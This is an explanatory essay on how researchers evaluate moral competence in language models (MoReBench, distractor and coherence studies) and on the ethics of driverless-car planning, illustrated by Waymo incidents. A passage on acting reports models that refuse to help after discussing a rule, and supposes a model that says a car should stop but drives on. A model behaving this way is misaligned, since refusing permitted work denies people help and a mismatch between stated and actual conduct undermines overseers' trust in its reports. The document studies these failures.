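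Julia Haas, May and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature* in 2026. It identifies three obstacles to testing for moral competence: imitation, the number of considerations that interact, and pluralism.

Haas and colleagues call imitation the facsimile problem. A model's training text contains the standard moral test questions and expert writing about them, so a good answer may only repeat a familiar pattern. They recommend new questions, designed to mislead a system that guesses what people want to hear. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes a half-brother. This may sound like incest even if nobody has done anything that people condemn as incest, and a model that reacts to the resemblance will get the case wrong.

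Interacting considerations, or "moral multidimensionality", raise the problem of counting cases again. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. The roadmap proposes test questions with replaceable parts, some morally relevant and some not. It also recommends varying the wording and format, because researchers have found models giving opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they chose from a list or replied briefly in their own words.

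Pluralism has two meanings in this debate. In May's account, moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life, so examiners may need different tests for different settings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes pluralism within the model, which can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without having a stable one of its own. An examiner can allow for varying standards by accepting several answers, but then has to check that the model doesn't switch between them whenever someone rephrases the question.

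Models also tend to miss disagreement among people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' verdicts on real dilemmas with human judgements. The models agreed with people when most people agreed, but failed to reflect the range of opinion when people were divided. They also relied on a narrower set of values than people did. A benchmark that rewards the majority's answer would not detect this.

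### The objection to moral benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a method of scoring the answers. In 2022, Travis LaCroix and Alexandra Sasha Luccioni argued that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical.

1. A benchmark needs correct answers to score against.
2. People do not agree on the correct answers to moral questions, and philosophers disagree about whether there are any.
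3. Whoever writes the answers therefore has to rely on particular values.
4. So the score measures agreement with those values, not how ethical the system is.

LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, and specifying whose values they are. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes how benchmarks that define moral competence differently lead to different conclusions about what models can do.

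The argument is a good reason to distrust any single number labelled "ethics", but it is less damaging to a test that needs no correct verdict. An examiner can check whether a model changes its answer when the truck is blue instead of red without knowing whether the car should stop. The second premise is also too broad. People disagree about which of Misselhorn's two groups the car should hit, but hardly anyone thinks a driver may ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, so a model that recommends doing so has failed by almost any standard.

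Another option is to grade the reasoning instead of the verdict. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing evaluations for mostly testing whether models match human judgements. MoReBench is the largest attempt to grade reasoning, but researchers disagree about its findings.

### MoReBench: marking the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) describes a test of 1,000 dilemmas. For each one, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for what good reasoning should include or avoid, and a second expert reviewed them. The 53 experts produced 23,018 criteria. The model advises a person in some dilemmas and has to act in others, for example as a research agent that could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

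Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically harmful) to +3 (critically important). Suppose the criteria for the cat case are mentioning the danger from the truck (+3), the children's safety (+3) and the cat's suffering (+2), and advising the car to swerve into oncoming traffic (−3). Avoiding the harmful advice earns 3 points, so an answer that does this and mentions the truck and the children, but not the cat, scores 9 out of 11, or 82%. Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. It scored about 76% on a standard measure of agreement with human markers. The best judge tested scored 77% and cost about 80 times as much.

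*MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. They satisfied over 80% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those about weighing considerations against each other. In one case, students relied too much on an AI chess tutor, but reducing its help might hurt them in an upcoming tournament. GPT-5-mini identified this trade-off. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the harm to the students' learning but did not weigh it against the tournament. Scores on MoReBench barely correlated with scores on mathematics and coding tests.

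These results come from the models' "thinking traces", the text they produce before answering. Some companies publish only a summary of this text, so a low score may partly reflect a short summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied only 27% of the criteria about weighing considerations. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) also reports scores for open-ended answers marked against the philosophers' lists. But on that test Gemini 2.5 Pro came first of 13 models, with 75.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4 came last, with 63.4%.

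A score of 70% is hard to interpret because nobody knows what a good human would get. MoReBench asked experts to write high-quality essays of about 500 words on 30 of the cases. These averaged 0.53, and essays by other experts defending the opposite conclusions averaged 0.55. The small difference suggests that the criteria do not favour one side. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, as the description of the scoring implies, the experts did worse than the models. But the printed formula gives scores from −1 to 1, on which 0.53 and 0.55 correspond to about 77% of the points. The figures cannot serve as a human baseline until it is clear which scale they are on.

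### When the models write the criteria

Zhu and Lazar think the test underestimates the models. The philosophers had to list everything a good answer might consider, while the models had to write one answer, and an answer that develops a single line of argument will leave out many reasonable points. For a fairer comparison, Zhu and Lazar asked models to list their own criteria for 100 of the cases, and had the same judge check how many of the philosophers' points appeared in those lists.

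| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's list | Score of the model's ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The three largest models captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, which is strong evidence that they can identify what people consider relevant. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, captured 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though its ordinary answers scored 18 percentage points lower than Gemini's. If a small model can write nearly as good a list as the best large one, either listing considerations is a fairly easy part of moral reasoning or the measure is too coarse to separate good lists from adequate ones.

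An imitator should also do well at listing moral considerations. Writers on ethics constantly mention autonomy, honesty, harm and fairness, so a model can include them in nearly any list without working out which one decides the case. A longer list also has more chances to match. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing criteria and organising an argument are different tasks. They interpret the results as showing that small models have the moral knowledge but use it less well.

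Across 11 models and 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points found only in the models' lists and 2,542 found only in the philosophers'. About 59% of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom, framing or uncertainty, such as separating facts from assumptions. The philosophers had slightly more unique points about consequences, harms and benefits (917 against 878). The models had therefore mostly added advice about how to think through a dilemma, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of this may not count as moral considerations.

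They also complain that the philosophers' criteria were often too specific. MoReBench told its experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but some combined several demands or required a particular phrase. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public cases and proposed more general wording where it found a problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the proposals. The revisions changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

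More general criteria are easier to satisfy, so scores were certain to rise somewhat. With the new wording, Gemma 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, scored 89.0%, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 90.2%. The rewritten test may be fairer, but it hardly distinguishes a small model from a leading one. Language models also proposed the changes, reviewed them and marked the answers. Zhu and Lazar have shown that scoring 70% on the original test is weak evidence of poor reasoning, but their results do not establish that 90% on the revised test is strong evidence of good reasoning.

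### What irrelevant details do

People who write benchmark dilemmas usually leave out morally irrelevant details. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps AI models. In their first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people answered 12 published dilemmas. They had to identify the relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs, but were not asked to decide which verdict was right.

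The researchers converted these comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which also ranks sports teams:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the scores of A and B. With human answers set at 0, GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, which means that it beat the human answer about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks.

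For the second experiment, the researchers used 12 unpublished stories, removed morally loaded words and placed the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Of the same six models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 now did significantly worse than people at identifying relevant features. Claude scored −0.35 and won about 41% of its comparisons. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as people. Professional philosophers took part this time and did no better than anyone else.

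The researchers had picked the best of several human answers for each story. Losing to these answers therefore doesn't show that a model is worse than an average person, and beating them in the first experiment was more impressive than beating typical answers would have been. The models may have done worse in the second experiment because its stories contained irrelevant details, or because the stories were new and the models couldn't rely on familiar examples. Either explanation is a reason to trust older benchmarks less.

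Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, isolated the effect of morally irrelevant details. They put a short, unrelated story, such as an account of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before a moral question. The questions included 687 with a clearly better answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. After an unpleasant story, Llama 3.2 3B was on average over 30% less likely to choose the action that followed the moral rule.

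That figure is the largest effect in the study, and it comes from a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, which did worse after every kind of story, even the pleasant ones. Compared with a neutral story, unpleasant ones reduced good choices by at most a little over 10% in any model. Much of the drop seems to come from having extra text before the question, whatever its mood. GPT-4.1, the only large model tested, was much less affected. The models had to reply with a single letter. Letting them reason first reduced the effect but did not remove it. Telling them to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and made some of them worse.

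People are distractible too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less so, though critics dispute some research of this kind. A model no more distractible than people may be acceptable as an adviser, but a manufacturer can sell thousands of copies that all react to the same distraction in the same way.

Lazar and his colleagues have since reached a more favourable conclusion about newer models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) introduced MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short moral cases. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of the cases, with and without the addition of Shaw's stories, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. The models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20, GLM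 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B.

To compare two lists without a human marker, the researchers used a program that converts text into numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Identical texts have a similarity of 1. Each model's lists for the original and altered cases had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed much the same. A far smaller model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, often scored little better than it would have on unrelated cases, so the measure can detect at least large failures.

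The measure could still miss a small but decisive change. It matches each feature to the closest one in the other list and averages the similarity scores. Suppose a model lists eight features for the cat case, and a distracting story makes it leave out the truck. If the other seven match at 0.9 and the truck's nearest match is 0.6, the average is 0.86, as high as the best models scored. Yet the omission changes the right answer, because without the truck the car should stop. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may be too coarse to detect some moral changes, and that a model could get a perfect score by giving the same vague list every time.

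The two results on distractors are compatible. Shaw's team mostly tested small models and looked at their choices, whereas the MORPH-1K team mostly tested large ones, gave them time to reason and looked at the features they listed. A model may list the same features after reading about a foul smell and still weigh them differently. Running Shaw's questions on the eight newer models would show whether their choices are as stable as the features they list.

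The form of a question can affect a verdict in ways other than distraction. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that models preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could depend on whether someone asked "should I stop?" or "should I keep going?". An examiner who asks only one of these questions could mistake a bias towards "no" for concern about the cat.

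### Coherence and agreement with the public

A test can also look for conflicts among a model's answers. If a model would save a child before a dog, and a dog before a cat, but a cat before a child, its answers can't all follow from one ranking, and the examiner doesn't need to know the right ranking to see this. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence by structural conditions of this general kind instead of comparing models with people. It concludes that agents built on language models lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment.

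Checking a system's verdicts for coherence exposes errors that would be missed if each case were examined separately. However, a coherent system can still be wrong, as one that always puts property before children would be. Some apparent conflicts are also legitimate, since holists expect a feature to count differently in different cases. An examiner therefore has to check that no relevant feature distinguishes two cases before calling the verdicts on them inconsistent.

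Agreement with the public is easier to measure. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave up to 10,000 driverless-car dilemmas to 75 versions of language models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT and Claude families among others. They ranged from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion adjustable numbers, with the sizes of the GPT and Claude models estimated. For each one, he calculated how strongly it favoured people over pets, the young over the old and so on, and then its overall distance D from the Moral Machine's human respondents. Distance fell with model size S according to

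D ∝ S^−0.10

so a model ten times larger was about 21% closer to the human answers. By the same formula, halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times larger. Size accounted for only half of the variation. Models that reasoned before answering were closer to people, especially the smaller ones.

This is an improvement in predicting a survey, though Takemoto calls it an improvement in moral judgement. The nine preferences include saving people of high status and healthy weight, so a model could move closer to the public by learning to sacrifice a homeless person to save an executive. The German rules for cars would forbid that. MoReBench, which scores reasoning, found no consistent advantage for larger models, and the smallest model in a family often scored best. Whether size helps therefore depends on whether the test measures agreement with the public or the reasoning a model shows.

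### A test based on the cat case

Someone approving a system for a particular job can combine the better parts of these methods. The following procedure tests whether a model's verdict on the cat, the truck and the children depends on the right features. It would also work for other cases, with different features.

1. Write the basic case and choose 20 features that can be changed, including some that should make no difference.
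2. Before seeing any answers, have several people with different moral views decide which features are relevant and which verdicts are defensible after each change.
3. Change each feature on its own, which gives 20 new cases.
4. Change every pair of features, which gives 190 more.
5. Write each of the 210 cases in 10 ways, varying the order of the facts, the format and whether the question is about stopping or keeping going. This gives 2,100 prompts.
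6. Put each prompt to the model several times, and record its reasons and how often it gives each verdict.

The basic case also needs to appear in all ten wordings, so that the examiner has something to compare with.

| Change | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The truck is not there | The car should stop |
| The driver is alone in the car | The verdict may stay the same, but the children should disappear from the reasons |
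| A toddler is in the road instead of the cat | The reasons should change; people may accept more than one verdict |
| The truck is blue instead of red | Nothing |
| A different song is on the radio | Nothing |
| A hedgehog is in the road instead of the cat | Depends on what the examiners decided about animals |

A relevant change doesn't always reverse the verdict. A driver alone would still be in danger from the truck, so it may still be right to keep going. But there should be less reason to do so without children aboard, and this may show up in how often the model gives that verdict. If it answers "keep going" 98 times in 100 with the children and 85 times in 100 without them, the children probably affect its decision. These frequencies are useful because, as Brophy warned, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

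Changing two features at a time tests whether the model can combine them. Suppose 12 of the 20 features are relevant and 8 are not. Then 66 pairs contain two relevant changes, which test for interactions such as the one between a truck and an open lane. Another 96 pairs contain one relevant change and one irrelevant one. The model should respond to these as it does to the relevant change alone, and if it doesn't, the irrelevant detail has affected its verdict. The remaining 28 pairs contain only irrelevant changes, so the verdict should stay the same.

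The examiner should count separately how often a system fails to change its answer when it should and how often it changes its answer when it shouldn't. A system that always says "keep going" never changes its answer wrongly, and one that answers at random will respond to many relevant changes by luck. A single combined score could make either system look competent.

Floridi's example has been public for ten years, so a model may have been trained on it. The examiner should repeat the test with unpublished cases with the same structure, perhaps a forklift, a stray dog and a visiting school class. A model that succeeds only with cats and trucks has probably memorized the example. If it handles new cases and new pairs correctly, it is either responding to the relevant features or using a proxy that matches them very closely.

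### How much an error-free test proves

Suppose a model makes no mistakes in n independent test cases. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, of about 3/n. With 3,000 cases, the limit is 1 in 1,000. A model with that error rate would have only about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in the test.

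| Independent cases without an error | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

With one error in 3,000, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1 in 630. A limit of 1 in 1,000 may be good enough for a model that suggests how to settle an argument about a neighbour's dog. But if a million people ask it about giving medicine to a child, the same limit allows up to about 1,000 wrong answers.

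The 2,100 prompts about the cat consist of 210 changes, each worded ten ways. A model that misunderstands what a truck can do will probably make the same mistake in all ten wordings, so the prompts are not independent cases. The 210 changes are not independent of each other either, and even if they were, a perfect result could only show that the error rate was likely below about 1 in 70. The cat test is good for finding out what a model responds to, but estimating how often the model goes wrong requires thousands of separate situations, chosen at random from those it will meet in use.

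The result applies only to the kinds of situations the examiner sampled. Testing a system on three thousand cases about pets and traffic puts no limit on how often it would err in cases about a child's surgery, or about traffic in a country whose roads the examiner left out. Floridi's objection was about situations nobody foresaw, and by definition nobody can draw a random sample of those.

The accuracy of the marking also limits what a test can show. An examiner cannot establish an error rate of 1 in 1,000 using a marker that is wrong in 1 case in 20, and the language model that marks MoReBench disagrees with people far more often than 1 time in 20. Kilov and colleagues compare using one model to judge another's moral sensitivity to having students mark each other's homework. Human markers recruited online are not an easy replacement, because estimates of the share of compromised survey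 responses range from 30% to 90%. To measure very low error rates, an examiner needs cases where the right response is beyond serious dispute and a simple program can recognise it.

### Noticing and acting

A perfect result on written cases doesn't show that a system can notice what matters in a scene, because whoever described the scene has already picked out the relevant details, such as the truck. Adding irrelevant sentences makes the test more realistic, but the writer has still selected everything the system reads.

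EgoNormia uses video filmed from the viewpoint of a person in a social situation to test whether models understand which behaviour is appropriate there. According to Zhu and Lazar, the best models that can process images did far worse on it than people. This is consistent with their own results on written dilemmas, because a model can know that a crying child needs comfort but fail to recognise from the video that the child is crying.

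Written tests also don't measure whether a system acts on its verdict. Pattison and colleagues found models that discussed whether a rule was unjust and then refused to help anyway, even though helping only required writing a different answer. An agent that controls equipment has to turn its verdict into a series of actions, often while pursuing a goal that someone else set. The MORPH-1K researchers say that their results don't carry over to moral competence in practice.

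An examiner can test whether a model acts on its stated judgement by giving it control of a simulated car. She first asks what the car should do about a cat in the road, then puts the model in that situation with a delivery deadline and working brakes. If the model says the car should stop when the road is otherwise empty, but then drives on to save 20 seconds, its written answer did not reliably predict its behaviour.

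## Applying the decision on the road

A driverless car has to identify a cat ahead and a truck behind from sensor readings, and both may have moved by the time it does.

### From sensor readings to a path

Companies keep much of their software secret, and designs differ, but in the classic design the car repeats four stages several times a second.

1. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detect an object in the road.
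2. A trained network classifies the object by giving a probability to each thing it might be, perhaps 95% for a cat, 4% for a plastic bag and 1% for a child.
3. Another program predicts where everything may be over the next few seconds. The cat may freeze or bolt, and the truck driver may or may not brake.
4. A planner generates many possible paths, each with a speed at every moment, and picks the one with the lowest expected cost.

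The expected cost of a path is

E = Σ P(o) × C(o)

where P(o) is the probability that the path leads to outcome o, C(o) is the cost that engineers have given that outcome, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. Suppose a car is passing a row of parked vans at 30 mph. The chance that a child runs out is 1 in 100,000, and slowing to 20 mph would save her but cost the passengers a few seconds, which the engineers have scored as 2 points. (The figures are invented.) If hitting a child costs 1,000,000 points, keeping up speed has an expected cost of 10, so the car slows down. At 100,000 points the expected cost is only 1, and the car carries on at 30. The engineers wrote no rule about vans or children, but they settled the matter when they chose the number.

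Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, expects most driverless cars to use a version of this called a partially observed Markov decision process. Because the car never sees the whole road, it keeps a "belief", a set of probabilities for the states the road might be in, and updates it after each observation. It then chooses actions by the reward it expects over a series of decisions. Solving such a problem exactly takes too long, as Stenseke's results imply, so engineers use approximations, which Roff points out cannot guarantee the best action.

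Some developers, including Tesla and the British company Wayve, instead train a large network to go more or less directly from camera images to driving. Such a car may have no readable list of penalties for different outcomes, in which case people have to infer from its driving how it weighs them.

### The case against trolley problems

Roff thinks this way of deciding makes the trolley problem a poor guide to the ethics of driverless cars. A car makes a long series of choices and is never certain of the result, whereas the person at the switch makes one choice and knows exactly what will follow. To learn what to do in a dilemma, the car might also need hundreds or thousands of practice dilemmas labelled with the right answers, which people have not agreed on. Roff would rather examine the objectives that engineers give the car and how they trade one against another.

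In *The problem with the trolley problem*, Beard adds that the story begins after the brakes have failed. The engineers of a real car must decide how large a risk of brake failure to accept, and when the car should pull over and call for help. Regulators already make decisions like this, and they require aeroplanes to be much safer than cars.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich worked with engineers at Stanford and was surprised that they spent their meetings on how a car should approach a pedestrian crossing. In *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, he explains that any car moving faster than walking pace can hit a child who runs out at the last second, but nobody would accept driving that slowly everywhere. Human drivers each choose their own balance between safety and speed. Himmelreich writes that "algorithms become policy" because the engineers choose that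 balance for every car in the fleet.

Engineers would still face this choice if they made cars copy human drivers. Himmelreich cites research in Portland in which twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones. A car that learned from those drivers might learn to do the same, just as a system trained on the Moral Machine would learn to give criminals less protection.

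Roff quotes a defence of trolley cases by the philosopher Patrick Lin, who says they isolate questions such as whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. Lin also thinks programmers bear more responsibility than a driver in an emergency, because programmers have time to get the answer right.

Roff's own account of planning suggests a further defence of testing cars with dilemmas. A planner that scores every outcome will produce an answer in a dilemma, even if nobody anticipated it. Two cars might drive almost identically for years even though one gives a passenger's life the same weight as ten pedestrians' lives. A simulated crash would quickly reveal the difference. Car-makers crash cars into concrete walls for a similar reason, although few motorists ever hit one. But dilemmas don't help decide how fast a car should pass a school, because its speed is already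 set by the time a dilemma begins.

### A planner that distributes risk

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp, of the Technical University of Munich, published a planner in 2023 that focuses on ordinary risks. Their paper, *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, defines a person's risk on a given path as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The planner bases its estimate of harm on factors such as speed, mass and whether the person is inside a vehicle. It then scores each path on the overall risk, how unequally people share it, and how badly off the worst-off person is.

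A simplified example shows why all three matter. A car overtaking a cyclist can keep its line or move out towards the oncoming traffic. The risks are invented and are given as chances per million of a serious injury.

| | Keep the line | Move out |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 1 | 3.5 |
| Cyclist's risk | 5 | 3.5 |
| Total risk | 6 | 7 |
| Difference between the two | 4 | 0 |
| Largest single risk | 5 | 3.5 |
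| Sum of the last three rows | 15 | 10.5 |

A planner that minimised only the total danger would keep the car on its line and leave the cyclist with most of that danger. With equal weight on all three measures, the car would move out, but it would keep its line again if the total counted six times as much as each of the others. Somebody therefore still has to choose the weights, though these now apply to principles rather than kinds of people.

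The Munich planner also considers who is responsible for creating a risk, and sets a maximum risk that the car should not impose on anyone if it has an alternative. It ignores age, as the German ethics rules require. It considers only people, so it gives no weight to harming a cat. The researchers tested it in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios rather than on real roads.

### A child 15 metres ahead

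Suppose a child steps out 15 m in front of a car and stays there. The road is dry and straight, the car has no room to swerve, it takes 0.5 seconds to start braking, and it then slows at a constant 7 m/s². If v is its starting speed in metres per second, it needs

0.5v + v²/14

metres to stop. If that is more than 15, it hits the child at a speed of

√(v² − 14 × (15 − 0.5v))

At 30 mph, or 13.4 m/s, the car covers 6.7 m before the brakes act. It then has 8.3 m left to slow down and hits the child at 8 m/s, about 18 mph. At 20 mph, it stops in about 10 m, before reaching the child.

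| Speed when the child appears | Distance needed to stop | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 10.2 m | No impact |
| 25 mph | 14.5 m | No impact |
| 30 mph | 19.6 m | 18 mph |
| 35 mph | 25.3 m | 27 mph |

Once the child appears, the planner has no moral choice left, because braking as hard as possible is the right response at every speed in the table. Whether she is hurt depends on the speed the planner set earlier, when its data showed only parked vehicles and perhaps a school nearby. Driving at 20 mph instead of 30 adds about seven and a half seconds over 200 m of road.

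A company can use faster reactions to make its cars safer or to let them drive faster. A person driving at 20 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to start braking hits the child at 17 mph, which is nearly the same impact speed as the machine's when it drives at 30 mph. A manufacturer could therefore let its cars go 10 mph faster than a careful driver and correctly claim that they are no more dangerous in this situation. It could also keep them to 20 mph, so that they avoid hitting the child.

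### A cat that may be a child

Now suppose that the object ahead is a cat with probability 0.99 and a child with probability 0.01. If the car doesn't brake hard, it will certainly hit the object and cause grave injury. If it does brake hard, it will certainly miss, but with probability p a child in the back seat suffers an equally grave injury, perhaps because a truck runs into the car. Count the injury to either child as 1 and the injury to the cat as w. Carrying on has an expected cost of 0.01 + 0.99w, and braking has an expected cost of p, so the car should brake if

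p < 0.01 + 0.99w

If the cat counts for nothing, the car should brake only when p is below 1%. Giving the cat some weight raises the threshold.

| Weight of the cat relative to a child | Brake if the risk to the child aboard is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.1% |
| 1/100 | 2% |
| 1/10 | 10.9% |
| 1 | 100% |

People who think a cat matters a thousandth as much as a child will rarely disagree here with people who think it doesn't matter at all, because the small chance that it is a child dominates the sum. Even a car built on a strict rule of humans first would often brake for cats, because it could not be sure that they were cats. The moral weight given to a cat matters more as the classifier becomes more certain that it is a cat. If the chance of a child falls to 1 in 1,000, giving the cat a weight of 1/1,000 doubles the threshold, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

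An error in the classifier has the same effect as a change in moral weights. Suppose the cat counts for nothing and the network reports a 0.5% chance of a child when the true figure is 1%. The car will then brake only if p is below 0.5%, as it would if its engineers had decided that a child in the road counts half as much as a child in the car.

### How well cars detect children and animals

In a study first released in 2023, Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors from the research literature on thousands of street images. The detectors missed children more often than adults, by a margin of about 20%. Children are smaller, and training images may contain fewer of them. However, the detectors used only camera images, and a robotaxi may also have lidar and radar, so the figure does not apply to cars in service.

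The Intercept reported in 2023 on internal documents from Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed. Staff wrote that Cruise cars might not take extra care around children. In one test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy and still struck it with a side mirror at 28 mph. Better detection alone would not have fixed the problem, since a car can detect a small pedestrian without predicting that she will behave like a child.

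Animals cause a different problem. In 2017, Volvo's engineers in Australia found that a system they had developed for large animals such as moose misjudged the distance to kangaroos. The system judged distance by where the animal met the ground, so a kangaroo in mid-hop looked farther away and then suddenly closer when it landed. The error came from an assumption about animals in general that had always held in Sweden, rather than from carelessly leaving kangaroos off a list.

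### The cat and the dogs

In October 2025 a driverless Waymo taxi in San Francisco killed KitKat, a cat who lived in a shop on 16th Street. Waymo first said that the cat had darted under the car as it was pulling away, but security video that Mission Local (2025) obtained showed that he had been under the stopped car for about 25 seconds. A woman was crouching by the front wheel, trying to coax him out. She stepped back, and within seconds the car drove off, running over him.

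Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that the cars lack "object permanence", the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. She said this was because they have no memory. That is too strong as a claim about all driverless cars, because the kind of planner Roff describes uses past observations to form its current belief. An engineer could have it remember that a cat went under the bumper and did not come out. It is also uncertain whether a human driver would have seen the cat, but most would have noticed the woman and wondered what she was doing. A planner that treats her only as something to avoid hitting stops taking her into account once she steps away. Her behaviour was the best evidence available about the cat, and using it requires the kind of noticing that Floridi thought machines lacked.

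Waymo offered sympathy and said it would donate to an animal charity, but no recall followed. It later said it had not mentioned the woman because it did not want her to feel blamed. KQED (2025) reported that Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, proposed a resolution asking the state to let counties decide whether to allow driverless cars.

A few weeks later another Waymo car in the city hit an unleashed dog, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’* (Guzman, 2023) describes an earlier collision. Waymo said its system had identified the dog, which ran out from behind a parked vehicle, but could not avoid it. If so, that car was in the same position as the one with the child 15 m ahead, and giving dogs more weight at the last moment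 would not have prevented the collision.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car with nobody in it hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph stretch. The girl fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

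Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) presents the crash as evidence that its cars are safe. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and Waymo estimates, using its own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both brake at 7 m/s², that difference means the human would have started braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car, which is believable.

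But the comparison starts both drivers at 17 mph, so it leaves out the car's choice of speed, which looks worse. With constant braking, the drop in the square of a car's speed depends only on how hard and how far it brakes. So a car that can slow from 17 mph to 6 in the space available could have stopped from just under 16. At 15 mph, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier, this car would probably not have reached her. The calculation is rough because both speeds are approximate, but a slower car would also have covered less ground before its brakes acted.

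The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, announced in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) that it would examine whether the car had exercised appropriate caution during school drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The car was within the posted speed limit where it hit the child, but whether 17 mph was right for that street at that hour is a matter of judgement.

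An alarming report does not always describe a failure. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a two-year-old girl fell on a pedestrian crossing in San Francisco in August 2026 as a Waymo car approached. Her father said that the car stopped within 13 feet (about 4 m) of her, and Waymo said that it would not have hit her. To tell whether this was a gentle stop or a very narrow escape, one would need to know how fast the car was going and when it began to brake.

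### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. This is close to a bright-line rule, and it exists to protect children who may run across the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove past them. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus while children were getting off.

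The cause was a conflict between two rules. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says it had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. That feature had caused no such trouble until a software release that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off. Both rules were sensible, but the new predictions made them apply at the same time, and the cars followed the rule about not holding up the bus when they should have kept waiting.

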